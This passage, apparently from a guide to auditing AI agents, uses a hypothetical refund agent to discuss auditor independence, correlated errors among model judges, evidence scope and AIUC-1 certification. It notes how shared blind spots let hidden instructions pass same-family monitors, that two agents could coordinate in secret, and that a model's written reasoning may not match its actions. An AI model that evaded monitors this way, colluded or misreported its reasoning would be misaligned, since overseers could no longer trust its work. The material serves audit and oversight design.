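Suppose the shop hires an outside firm, whose agent uses Model A and reads the harness's log through the shop's own MCP server. The audit gets 2 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence. If the firm refuses to say which model its agent uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. The evidence grade is the lowest among the records the conclusion depends on, so one rewritable approval log can lower the whole grade. At any grade, a named person with authority to withhold the opinion has to sign it. The auditing agent may only collect evidence and suggest findings.

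A person who rechecks a refund by hand shares no AI components with the refund agent, so that check can earn a 3 on this axis. A simple program that compares the payment ledger with the approvals can also earn a 3, provided it doesn't fetch the ledger through the shop's connector. If it does and the connector stops after 1,000 entries, the program will miss the same refunds as every other check that uses the connector. Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn of an error that no list of components would reveal. If the engineer who wrote the Hold rule also wrote the checking program, the rule and the program may both treat two $75 refunds on one order as unrelated.

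The evidence grades fit some records badly. A record needs signatures and an outside witness for a grade of 2, so on a literal reading the payment provider's unsigned ledger gets at most a 1. But the shop can't edit that ledger, so it is better evidence than the harness's log, which has the same grade.

### The weakest link

The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

$$g = \min(P, S, E).$$

Ghanem and Al-Bander defend this by considering someone who wants a good report that the agent doesn't deserve. That person could get one by controlling the auditor, falsifying the records, or exploiting a blind spot that the auditor shares with the agent. A high grade on one axis doesn't stop an attack on another. The outside firm's audit, graded 2, 0 and 1, therefore gets 0 overall rather than the average, 1.

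The rule assumes that a 2 for control is worth about as much as a 2 for shared components, but nothing guarantees this. The three scales only rank arrangements. If someone split one level of the control scale in two, some overall grades would change even though the audits hadn't. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this, and their numerical model shows the effect. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 catches and reports 51.6% of faults of the type it handles worst. The corresponding figure for an outside firm with grades of 2, 2 and 2 is 45.8%, although its overall grade is higher.

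One comparison tested ways of combining the three grades across all 64 possible combinations. The average gave an audit more credit than the model did in 92% of cases, the minimum in 27% and the product in 16%. The product gave less credit than the model in 34% of cases, and the minimum in 23%. The minimum is therefore a useful warning about a weak audit, but a poor way to choose between two audits. A buyer should ask for all three grades, which Ghanem and Al-Bander require every report to include.

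Buyers should also ask who assigned the grades. A company that sells verification services gave itself a 2 for control, and its author acknowledged that a self-assigned grade is a claim that rates 0 for control.

### The chance that two reviewers both miss a fault

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability $p$, and their misses have correlation $r$. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ equal 1 when the reviewer misses the fault and 0 otherwise. Each has variance $p(1-p)$, so their covariance is $r\,p(1-p)$. The covariance is also the probability that both miss, minus $p^2$. Therefore

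$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of $r = 0.44$, both miss about 5%. If $r = 1$, both miss the same 10%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

For a panel of $n$ reviewers, the usual measure compares how much the panel's average vote varies with how much it would vary if the reviewers were independent. The variance of the average is $\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$, which equals that of a smaller, independent panel of size

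$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Nine judges with $r = 0.44$ are equivalent to $9/4.52$, or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise that number above $1/r$, which is about 2.3.

Ghanem and Al-Bander got the 0.44 by working backwards from a reported result of "roughly two" votes. The measured correlation was slightly lower. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. It counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes.

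The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes when the models had to choose the better of two responses.

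Using another company's model as the auditor helps only partly, because models from different families still tend to make the same errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Better models may make the problem worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models. These studies tested answers, labels and preferences rather than audits of agents, so the shop can't take a value of $r$ from them, but they are good reason not to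 assume that Model B is an independent check on Model A.

### Why "two votes" can mislead

The number of effective votes describes the panel's average vote. An auditor may care more about the chance that a fault gets past every reviewer, and the correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine that chance. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this objection to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their study.

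Two explanations can produce the same correlation. In one, the reviewers share a blind spot, so that certain faults get past all of them every time, and otherwise they miss faults independently. In the other, some faults are simply harder than others, but each new reviewer has a fresh chance of noticing them. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.4375, the results are:

| Reviewers | All miss the fault, if they share a blind spot | All miss the fault, if faults vary in difficulty |
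|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

If reviewers miss the same faults because they share a blind spot, adding more than two gains almost nothing. More reviewers do help if the shared misses come from some faults being harder to spot, but nine would still let through about as many faults as two independent ones. Measurements on pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these causes, so the auditor would have to plant known faults and count how many get past panels of three or more. For example, a hidden instruction that works on every agent with Model A would exploit a shared blind spot, and adding more of those agents as reviewers wouldn't help.

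### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander's best-known figure is for an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads ordinary logs. In their model, this audit catches and reports only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, even counting only the types of fault it could in principle detect.

Imagine 1,000 faults, with a miss rate of 10% for each agent.

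1. The first agent misses 100 faults.
2. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of an agent's misses have a shared cause. The second agent therefore also misses 90 of the 100.
3. The second agent can still miss some of the other 910 faults. For its total miss rate to be 10%, it must miss them at a rate $q$ with $0.09 + 0.91q = 0.10$, so $q$ is about 1.1%.
4. Of the 10 faults that the first agent missed for its own reasons, the second misses about 0.11 and catches 9.89. That is 9.9% of the original 100.
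5. They assume that the internal team reports a fault with probability 0.6 once the agent has caught it. Then $0.099 \times 0.6 \approx 0.059$.

Ghanem and Al-Bander say that they chose the 10%, the 90% and the 0.6 rather than measuring them, so the study doesn't measure any deployed agent. If the shared part of the misses is between 80% and 95%, and the reporting probability is between 0.4 and 0.8, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. This range still assumes that most misses are shared. The model also leaves out faults that the human team finds without the agent, and it doesn't penalize false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would get full marks.

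This audit completely misses two other types of fault: an operator rewriting the log afterwards and secret coordination between the two agents. This result follows from the assumption that ordinary logs contain no trace of either fault, so it doesn't depend on the 90% or the 0.6. The assumption is reasonable for a rewritten log if the auditor has no second record to compare it with.

The model is more useful for comparing ways to spend an audit budget. An outside firm that uses the same model family and has tamper-evident records catches and reports 8.9% of faults in its worst category. The internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 reaches 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption about how much its different components help. The exact numbers mean little, but a company that pays an outsider to run the same model over the same data is probably spending its money on the wrong thing.

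### What current rules require

The rules that auditors follow today mostly concern control. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe independence in the professional codes, such as the international code of ethics for accountants, as a yes-or-no determination that the auditor has no compromising interests or relationships. This is slightly too simple, since their own comparison of earlier work credits the codes with partly graded independence. A firm could satisfy the codes and still use Model A to audit an agent that runs on Model A.

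ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it regulates their impartiality, or freedom from interests that could bias a decision, but doesn't cover shared components or the integrity of evidence. They suggest that certification bodies could start reporting the three grades now. British government guidance from September 2026 recommends testing by people outside the AI project team but doesn't specify how independent they should be.

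Other proposals concern the companies that build the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a non-profit think tank working out how to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage co-wrote, proposes that auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models used only internally. The paper recommends the lowest of AVERI's assurance levels, mentioned in the discussion of audit depth, as a baseline and the next level as a near-term goal for leading developers.

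Assurance levels and independence grades measure different things. An auditor could have deep access to a company's systems but use that company's model to analyse what she finds. Another could share no components with the company but have too little access to find anything.

AVERI's funding shows how hard it is to avoid every conflict of interest. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview, AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, a summary of a news report, lists among the donors AIUC, which would gain from wider demand for audits. Readers should know about these ties, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

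### Who pays the auditor

If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to plans for governments to license private bodies to certify AI developers. If those bodies compete for customers, a developer can choose the most lenient one. The article proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk also has capital at stake.

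AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The accredited auditor collects the other evidence and writes the report. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to that of the credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

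AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, responded to the comparison with rating agencies in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Kvist confirmed that agent developers pay for their own certification, at prices that start in five figures and can reach six. But he argued that the rating agencies stood to lose only trust when their ratings failed, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". He also pointed to UL, the safety mark on electrical products, which he said insurers created because they had data on what went wrong and a direct reason to set strict standards.

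The strength of this reply depends on who bears the losses. Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies while established insurers hold the risk. The insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on those policies, so large claims would reduce or eliminate its income. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells security testing, also says that AIUC earns commission and that a licensed insurer would pay the claims.

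An invented example shows the difference. Suppose AIUC makes $50,000 by certifying an agent that it should have failed, and the agent's weakness adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a $5 million claim. If the claim would cost AIUC $200,000 in commission, the expected costs are

$$0.05 \times \$200{,}000 = \$10{,}000 \quad\text{for AIUC},$$
$$0.05 \times \$5{,}000{,}000 = \$250{,}000 \quad\text{for the insurer}.$$

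The insurer has a strong reason to want a strict test, but AIUC would still net $40,000 by being lenient. Kvist also argues that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses and put it out of business. If one large claim would do that, leniency becomes unprofitable once the business is worth more than $1 million, because 5% of $1 million is $50,000. His argument therefore holds if insurers can tell a lax test from bad luck and are willing to leave. It is weaker while claims are rare and everyone is still learning what a normal loss looks like.

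The insurance also gives AIUC no financial reason to certify carefully when the certified company has no policy. Certified companies may buy insurance, but Mindgard describes the two products as separate. Even when a company has a policy, AIUC loses income only if harm leads to a covered claim. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes a policy that covers data leaks and financial loss from false output. If the refund agent wrongly refused thousands of small refunds and nobody sued, the insurer might pay nothing.

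AIUC also sometimes helps its clients to pass. In the same interview, Dattani said that AIUC had to help its smallest customer, which had two or three employees, implement the required security measures and fix problems found in testing. A tester that then checks those measures is partly reviewing its own work, which accountants treat as a separate threat to independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander's control scale has no obvious place for this, because the tester is a separate organisation but helped implement the measures it is checking.

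Schellman, the accredited auditor, works under stricter limits. It says it acts only as an assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits. According to a consultant's listing on AWS (2026), AIUC-1's impartiality requirements prevent the auditing organisation from also doing preparatory work. These limits protect the independence of Schellman's work, but AIUC is responsible for the attacks on the agent. A buyer should ask who designed each safeguard as well as who tested it.

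Some people doubt that insurers can replace a public authority. In The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that nothing substitutes for government regulation, and Kvist himself wants governments to regulate catastrophic risks such as AI-designed bioweapons. An insurer's incentive weakens when a possible loss far exceeds the policy's limit, because the insurer pays no more than that limit.

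A simpler change for the refund agent would be for the bank that relies on the claim to appoint and pay the auditor itself. The bank could refuse to process the shop's payments unless the shop gives the auditor access to its records. The shop might still end up paying for the audit through the bank's fees, but it would no longer choose the auditor or decide whether to rehire it each year.

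## Documenting the evidence and the findings

The bank that relies on the refund agent will probably read a report of a few pages. The audit file behind it is much longer and contains the exports, test results, log samples and notes on which the auditor based her conclusions. An auditor who took no part in the work should be able to use the file to repeat a sample of the tests. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect an outsider to be able to trace each conclusion in the report to records in the file.

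Much of the file should stay out of the report. The bank doesn't need customers' complaints or the time each staff member took over an approval, and a list of attacks that worked would be dangerous if it leaked. But the report has to include the scope statement, the evidence behind each finding and the limits of that evidence, because the bank can't judge the findings without them.

### What each kind of evidence leaves out

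| Object | Usual evidence | Who produces it, and when | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Export of instructions, tool schemas and rules, with hashes | The shop's engineers or the platform, on the day of the export | The settings on any other day |
| Configuration | Screenshot of a settings page | Whoever took it, at that moment | Whether the running agent had loaded those settings |
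| Permissions | Export of account rights and key settings | The database and the payment provider, on the day of the export | Which other programs hold the same key |
| Permissions | Test calls with the agent's credentials | The auditor, during the test | What the credentials allowed in March |
| Guardrails | Results on benign and adverse cases | The auditor, against one version and threshold | How the guardrail handles attacks nobody tried |
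| Guardrails | Log of blocks and approvals | The guardrail or the approval system, at each decision | Bad actions that went through unnoticed |
| Run records | Sample of the harness's logs | The harness during the run; the auditor picks the sample later | Actions that the harness never logged |
| Run records | Payment ledger | The payment provider, at each payment | Whether anyone approved the refund |

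The auditor should record when each event happened and when someone collected the evidence of it. If an engineer exports March's harness log in June, people at the shop have had three months to change it. The auditor can reduce doubts by running the export herself, or watching the engineer do it, and saving the query with its output. The saved query lets others check whether the export left out relevant records. A query that excludes accounts with "test" in the name, for example, would also drop a customer called Testa.

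A log sample is of little use to a second auditor without the list it came from and the method of selection. For a random sample, the file should also include the random seed, so that someone else can draw the same runs. For tests, the file should include every attempt. If an attack on the email classifier succeeded on the ninth try, recording only that attempt would make the classifier look worse than it is, while leaving it out would hide the failure.

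### What a single record covers

A record can cover less than it seems to, even if nobody has altered it. Ghanem and Al-Bander take their main example from Certisyn, the verification company mentioned in the discussion of hashes. Its program read pages at 3,413 public addresses and recorded a hash of each, but it stopped reading each page at 8,388,608 bytes. At 74 addresses it got exactly that many bytes, which suggests the pages were longer. At 8 others the page arrived compressed, and the program cut it off at the limit before expanding it. The expanded files were larger than 8,388,608 bytes, so a search for files of exactly that size would have missed them.

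The hashes were correct for the bytes the program had read. Certisyn could have earned the highest evidence grade by signing them, having an outsider witness them and producing them on attested hardware, but they would still have covered only the beginning of each page. The counts are a vendor's measurements of its own system, so they show how this failure happens but not how common it is elsewhere.

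To guard against it, Ghanem and Al-Bander attach a declared scope to every record on which a conclusion depends. It answers three questions: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why. Suppose the payment provider's export tool stops at 500 rows, while its monthly statement counts 600 refunds. The declaration for the March ledger would be:

| Question | Entry |
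|---|---|
| Did the observation finish? | No. The export stopped at its limit of 500 rows |
| What is the population? | All refunds issued with the agent's payment key, 1–31 March 2026 |
| What is missing, and why? | The last 100 refunds of the month, because of the row limit |

The file's hash would match, and every row would be genuine. The auditor notices that 100 refunds are missing only because she has a count from outside the file. She can still use the file as evidence about the 500 refunds it contains, but a $5,000 refund could be among the missing 100.

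Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the declaration separate from the evidence grade, since a complete record may be easy to alter and an incomplete one may be well protected. They also want the report to give the share of important records that have a declaration. There can be a serious gap even when the share is high. If the payment ledger is the only one of 40 records without a declaration, the share is 97.5%, but the bank has no basis for relying on the refund totals. Listing the undeclared records by name would be better.

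If anyone has measured how well the auditor's method detects faults, the report should give both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because a method that flags everything will detect every fault. Certisyn tested its own instrument on 60 clean cases and reported no false alarms, which at 95% confidence puts the false-alarm rate below about 5% for similar cases. It didn't plant any hidden instructions for an agent, so the result is weak evidence of how the instrument would perform in audits like this one.

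### Documents that cover part of the job

Zhao's claim-check worksheet is the existing form closest to an audit report. After the four parts of an auditable claim, it has fields for the result, for gaps and next steps, and for what an auditor could not determine even with every record. The next steps make an undecided result useful. In the email case, they include logging an identifier that links each email to its grant. For the refund agent, the last field would include whether the approver understood the request. Zhao advises operators to fill in the worksheet before publishing a claim and to keep the two together. The worksheet has no field for how serious a finding is or how independent the auditor was.

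Nian and colleagues propose the Auditability Card, which has six questions about what an agent system records. They filled in part of one for their own firewall, Aegis. The last column does the same for the refund agent, with invented answers:

| Question | Aegis | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls with arguments, output, time and decision | Tool calls with arguments |
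| Which phases of a run? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls; no delegation between agents | Calls and approvals; no retries |
| Which policies can a program check? | Configurable structural rules | The $100 rule; not "settle complaints politely" |
| Who was responsible? | The immediate executor and session; only part of the chain before it | The agent and the customer's login; not the fraud agent |
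| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | Nothing; engineers can edit it |
| What if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | The payment provider's ledger shows refunds but no approvals |

An auditor can read such a card in a minute and see which claims she could check. The card doesn't contain any results, so an agent with an excellent card could still break its policy every day. Nian and colleagues suggest that agent frameworks generate part of the card from their own settings. That would save work, but the auditor would still have to open some logs and check that the promised fields are there. The group has not yet fully audited a deployed system this way, and it gives no guidance on how good the answers need to be.

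Developers write system cards and safety cases, usually before release. A system card describes a model or product, its capabilities and the safety tests it went through. The refund agent's auditor can use Model A's card to see which version the developer tested and with which safeguards, but the results come from the developer's harness, not the shop's.

A safety case depends on assumptions. One for the refund agent might conclude that nobody can extract more than $3,000 a day, assuming that the payment provider enforces this limit and that no second key exists. The auditor can put each assumption on its own worksheet and check it. Worksheets complement a safety case well because a persuasive argument may depend on a setting that has since changed.

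*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing datasets and models to the public. The document, NIST AI 300-1, is the first public draft of a voluntary standard that NIST plans to propose for international adoption. The dataset template has seven main fields and the model template has eight. Only one field in each is required, and it must contain enough information to identify the dataset or model. A company could therefore conform to the basic model template by giving only a model's name and version.

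The draft uses "model" to mean the architecture and parameters alone, which excludes even the classifiers that act as guardrails. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had already proposed excluding whole systems from a topic that might have included them. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting systems are less mature, and that they found no principled way to include some components but not others. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, disagrees. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, it argues that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist.

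Zhao suggested that NIST make a smaller change by adding a question about what decides whether an action takes effect once the model has requested it. For the refund agent, the answer would include the approval rule and the limit on the payment key. The question would give NIST a basis for choosing which components to include without describing the entire system. NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that may be final. The July draft still appears to be the latest version.

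| Document | What it describes | Fields | Missing for an audit of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-check worksheet | One claim | Original wording; policy and version; actions and period; records and writers; decision rule; result; gaps; what is out of reach | Severity; the auditor's independence |
| Auditability Card | What an agent system records | Actions; phases; checkable policies; responsibility; integrity; missing logs | Whether the agent complied |
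| System card | A model or product at release | Varies; usually capabilities, safety tests and safeguards | The shop's permissions and records |
| Safety case | An argument that a system is safe | Conclusion; steps of the argument; evidence; assumptions | Proof that the assumptions hold at the shop |
| NIST model template | A model | Identity; intended use; usage rights; design; training; evaluation; maintenance; governance | Tools, permissions and guardrails |

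### What agent developers publish

Few developers publish even basic information about their agents' safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and kept those that were available to the public, could work with little supervision and had write access to a computer. Each agent also had to meet at least one test of impact. It qualified if it had at least 10,000 searches or, for open-source agents, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also qualified if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, appeared in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group), or had signed one of two sets of AI safety commitments. The final 30 are 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 tools for automating business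 processes.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information, and at least one other researcher checked each entry. They also corresponded with developers but did not test how the agents behaved. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists the eight fields that concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a controlled environment), risk evaluation, safety evaluation, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents.

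The AI Agent Index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries, or 56%. That count combines all eight safety fields, so it doesn't give the number of developers who describe their guardrails. The Index's website reports that 227 of all 1,350 entries lack information, which means only 92 of the 1,110 entries outside the safety fields do, or 8%. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards.

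Most of these agents use a model from another company, but that company's system card is no substitute for documentation of the agent itself. As Staufer says in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), behaviour critical to safety also comes from the agent's own planning, tools, memory and policies.

The Index covers prominent general-purpose agents, so the refund agent wouldn't qualify, and the percentages may not apply to small vendors. Some developers may also show test reports to customers privately. The counts are nine months old, and agents change quickly. Auditors also need the distinction Staufer and colleagues make between "None found", which they write when they found no public information about a feature, and "None", which they write only when they could confirm that the agent lacks it.

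### A finding about the payment key

A finding has five parts: the condition the auditor found, the criterion she judged it against, the evidence, the consequence and the remedy. For the refund agent's payment key, it could read as follows, with invented dates:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The agent's payment key can issue refunds of any amount. |
| Criterion | The shop's Refund profile limits the key to $500 per refund. |
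| Evidence | The provider's export of the live key's settings, which the auditor downloaded on 8 April 2026, has no maximum. On 9 April she sent refunds of $101, $501 and $5,000 to the dummy account, using a test key with the same settings, and the provider paid all three. The secret store's access list of 8 April includes two programs besides the harness. |
| Consequence | Either program, or anyone who copies the key, can pay out more than $500 without approval. The complete March ledger has no refund above $94. The auditor did not examine other months. |
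| Remedy | By 30 April, the head of payments replaces the key with one that the provider limits to $100 per refund and $3,000 in any 24 hours. A separate key, which only the approval system can read, pays larger refunds. The auditor then checks that the provider refuses $101 and still pays $60. |

The criterion is the Refund profile because the shop wrote a definite number into it. The refund policy would be the wrong criterion because it requires approval of large refunds, and the agent issued no large refunds in March.

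The $101 refund was within the profile's limit. It belongs in the evidence because it shows that the test key worked, so if the larger amounts had been refused, the auditor could have attributed the refusal to the limit rather than a faulty key. Under "consequence", the auditor separates what could happen from what did. As a remedy, the auditor recommends a new key because lowering the limit on the old one would still let anyone with a stolen copy issue small refunds.

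### When the evidence is missing

Now suppose the provider refuses to export the key's settings and its terms forbid test payments, so the auditor has only the shop's statement that the limit is $500. The condition becomes "The auditor could not determine whether the key has a limit", and the remedy is for the shop to obtain the settings. She shouldn't write "no limit found", because a reader couldn't tell whether she had checked and found none or had been unable to check.

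How this affects the overall conclusion depends on which claim needed the evidence:

| Evidence | "The key can't pay more than $500" | "Staff approved every refund above $100 in March" |
|---|---|---|
| The key has no limit. The complete ledger shows that no order received more than $100 within 24 hours | Contradicted | Supported, but the approval rule never had to act |
| The key's settings are unavailable. The ledger is the same | Undecidable | Supported, but the approval rule never had to act |
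| The key has no limit. The ledger export stops at 500 of 600 refunds | Contradicted | Undecidable |
| The key has no limit. The ledger has a $150 refund by the agent, and the complete approval log has no approval for it | Contradicted | Contradicted |

Accountants make a similar distinction. They give an adverse conclusion if they find errors that are both serious and widespread. If they can't get enough evidence, they qualify the conclusion or, in the worst cases, decline to give one.

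An undecided result doesn't count as a pass, because the bank can't rely on the $500 limit whether the auditor found no limit or couldn't check. The shop has to replace the faulty key if the auditor found no limit, but only has to produce a document if the auditor couldn't check. If the document then shows a $500 limit, the finding no longer applies. If the shop had the settings and lost or withheld them, that is a separate record-keeping finding, as it would be for a lost log.

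### How much to publish

Detailed documentation helps buyers decide whether a product suits them, but some of the same details help people attack it. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge this conflict and leave each organisation to decide how to balance the two. They recommend omitting information that is unsuitable for the public, and mention tiered access and separate versions for different audiences as options.

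For each detail, the auditor can ask how much work publishing it would save an attacker. Anyone can discover the $100 approval rule by requesting refunds of different sizes, so hiding it achieves little. If the email classifier misses addresses with digits spelled out as words, publishing that would give attackers a working method. Similarly, until the shop replaces the payment key, anyone who read about its missing limit in a public report would know which key to steal.

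These details belong in a restricted version for the bank. The public version can include them after the shop has fixed the problem and the auditor has tested the fix. If other companies use the same classifier, the auditor should also tell the classifier's vendor, because those companies remain exposed while the weakness stays secret.

Most of the information that the Index looked for carries much less risk. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that an outside firm tested an agent in May, which version it tested or how many cases it used. Security is therefore a poor explanation for why 23 agents have no information on third-party testing. Whether to publish miss rates is harder to decide, because they show attackers which shop is the easier target. But a buyer can't compare two guardrails without them, and a determined attacker can estimate them through repeated attempts, so the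 case for publishing them is usually stronger.

An operator may also call an embarrassing finding a security matter to keep it out of the public version. To make this harder, the auditor can state in that version how many findings are withheld, how serious they are and when they will be released. The public version can also include a hash of the full report, so the bank and the shop's other partners can check that they all received the same report.

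## Certification schemes and legal duties

The shop may already hold a certificate and offer it to the bank instead of a new audit. How much the bank can rely on it depends on what the auditor had to examine. AIUC-1 covers a particular agent, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI, and SOC 2 covers a company's controls over its systems and data. Governments have added frameworks and laws that vary widely in how directly they address an agent's settings.

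### The controls in AIUC-1

LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a summary by a company that evaluates AI systems, gives 49 controls in six domains for the version of January 2026:

| Domain | Controls | Examples that affect the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Limit the agent to data its task needs (A003); keep one customer's data from another (A005) |
| Security | 9 | Outside tests with hostile input (B001); prevent unauthorized agent actions (B006) |
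| Safety | 12 | Test before deployment (C002); flag high-risk outputs for a person to review (C007) |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003); outside tests of tool calls (D004) |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves changes (E004); log the agent's activity (E015) |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use for cyber attacks (F001) |

Most of the safety controls concern what an agent writes, such as offensive replies or unapproved health advice. The shop's bank cares more about a wrong payment than a rude email, so the important controls for the bank are B006, D003, D004 and E015.

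B006 and D003 overlap. Under B006, the operator limits the agent's access and actions to those that fit its context and declared objectives. Under D003, the operator prevents tool calls that carry out unauthorized actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond the agent's scope. An auditor could reasonably use B006 to question a database account that can delete orders, and D003 to question a refund tool that accepts $5,000.

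Neither control sets a numerical limit. The operator declares the agent's objectives, and a broader declaration covers more actions. If the shop declares that the agent "resolves customer complaints", a $5,000 refund might count as consistent with that objective. Two certified refund agents could therefore have limits of $100 and $10,000. This latitude is deliberate, at least for finance. AIUC wrote in its submission to the Financial Stability Board that the institution, not the assessor, decides whether a deployment falls within the institution's risk appetite.

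### The evidence behind the certificate

AIUC's submission describes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorized refund, and lists the evidence an assessor would collect about it. *Log model activity* and *Third-party testing of tool calls*, both from myctrl.tools, reproduce the standard's wording as of April 2026 and give more detail on the logging and testing controls.

| Item | Typical evidence |
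|---|---|
| D003.1 | The configuration that authorizes and validates tools |
| D003.2 | Rate or transaction limits |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls |
| D003.4 (supplemental) | Human approval for sensitive actions |
| D004.1 | An outside assessor's report on tool-call tests |
| E015.1 | A screenshot of the logging code or settings, or sample log entries |
| E015.2 | A screenshot of retention periods, access rights and removal of personal data |
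| E015.3 (supplemental) | Proof of tamper protection, such as storage that nobody can overwrite |

The supplemental items matter to the bank because an agent could be certified without them. Human approval is supplemental, so a vendor could get a certificate for a refund agent on the Notify setting, where the agent pays refunds first and notifies staff afterwards. Tamper protection is supplemental too, so the shop's engineers might be able to edit the logs of a certified agent. A buyer who cares about either one has to look for it in the audit report.

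An operator that adopts E015.3 may still have incomplete logs. The control covers sequence integrity, meaning that a reader can detect gaps, omissions and reordering. An auditor could tell from numbered entries that someone had deleted entry 512, but not that the harness had never logged a refund, as the experiments by Dai and colleagues with falsified logs showed. To find that refund, the auditor still needs the payment provider's ledger.

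The typical evidence for E015.1 is also limited for a policy about money. The sample fields are timestamps, inputs, outputs and user actions. D003.3 adds records of tool calls, but AIUC goes further in its own advice to the Financial Stability Board. It recommends recording each call's parameters and results, the identities and permissions the agent used, the decision at each policy check, and every approval, override and exception. An auditor could use those fields to determine whether a $150 refund had approval, which might not be possible from a log of inputs and outputs.

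AIUC gave this advice because the Board's draft practices treated a model's written reasoning as useful documentation. AIUC objected that this reasoning may not match the steps the model took, as the draft's own annex states, and that storing it creates privacy and security risks. It would allow summaries of the reasoning as a supplement, provided readers treat them as unverified. This is a sensible rule for the refund agent. If the model writes "the manager approved this", that is evidence only of what the model wrote, so the auditor should look for the approval elsewhere.

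D004 is the control most like the attacks described earlier in this audit. The operator appoints outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months, and keeps records of their qualifications and independence. Their report must include the methods, the findings, the fixes with dates, and the risk taxonomy they tested against. The operator draws up this taxonomy, a list of the harms that matter for the application, under another control, C001. If the shop's list omits split payments, a tester who follows it may never try two refunds of $75 on one order. An auditor should therefore read the taxonomy before the results.

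The April wording sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum failure rate. Vendors sometimes publish the number of tests. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. If an agent passed all 417 independent tests of one kind, its failure rate on similar cases would probably be below 1%. But the number of tests alone doesn't give a failure rate, and a category can have very few tests even when the average is high. The buyer needs separate results for tool calls.

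### From scoping to certificate, and the next quarter

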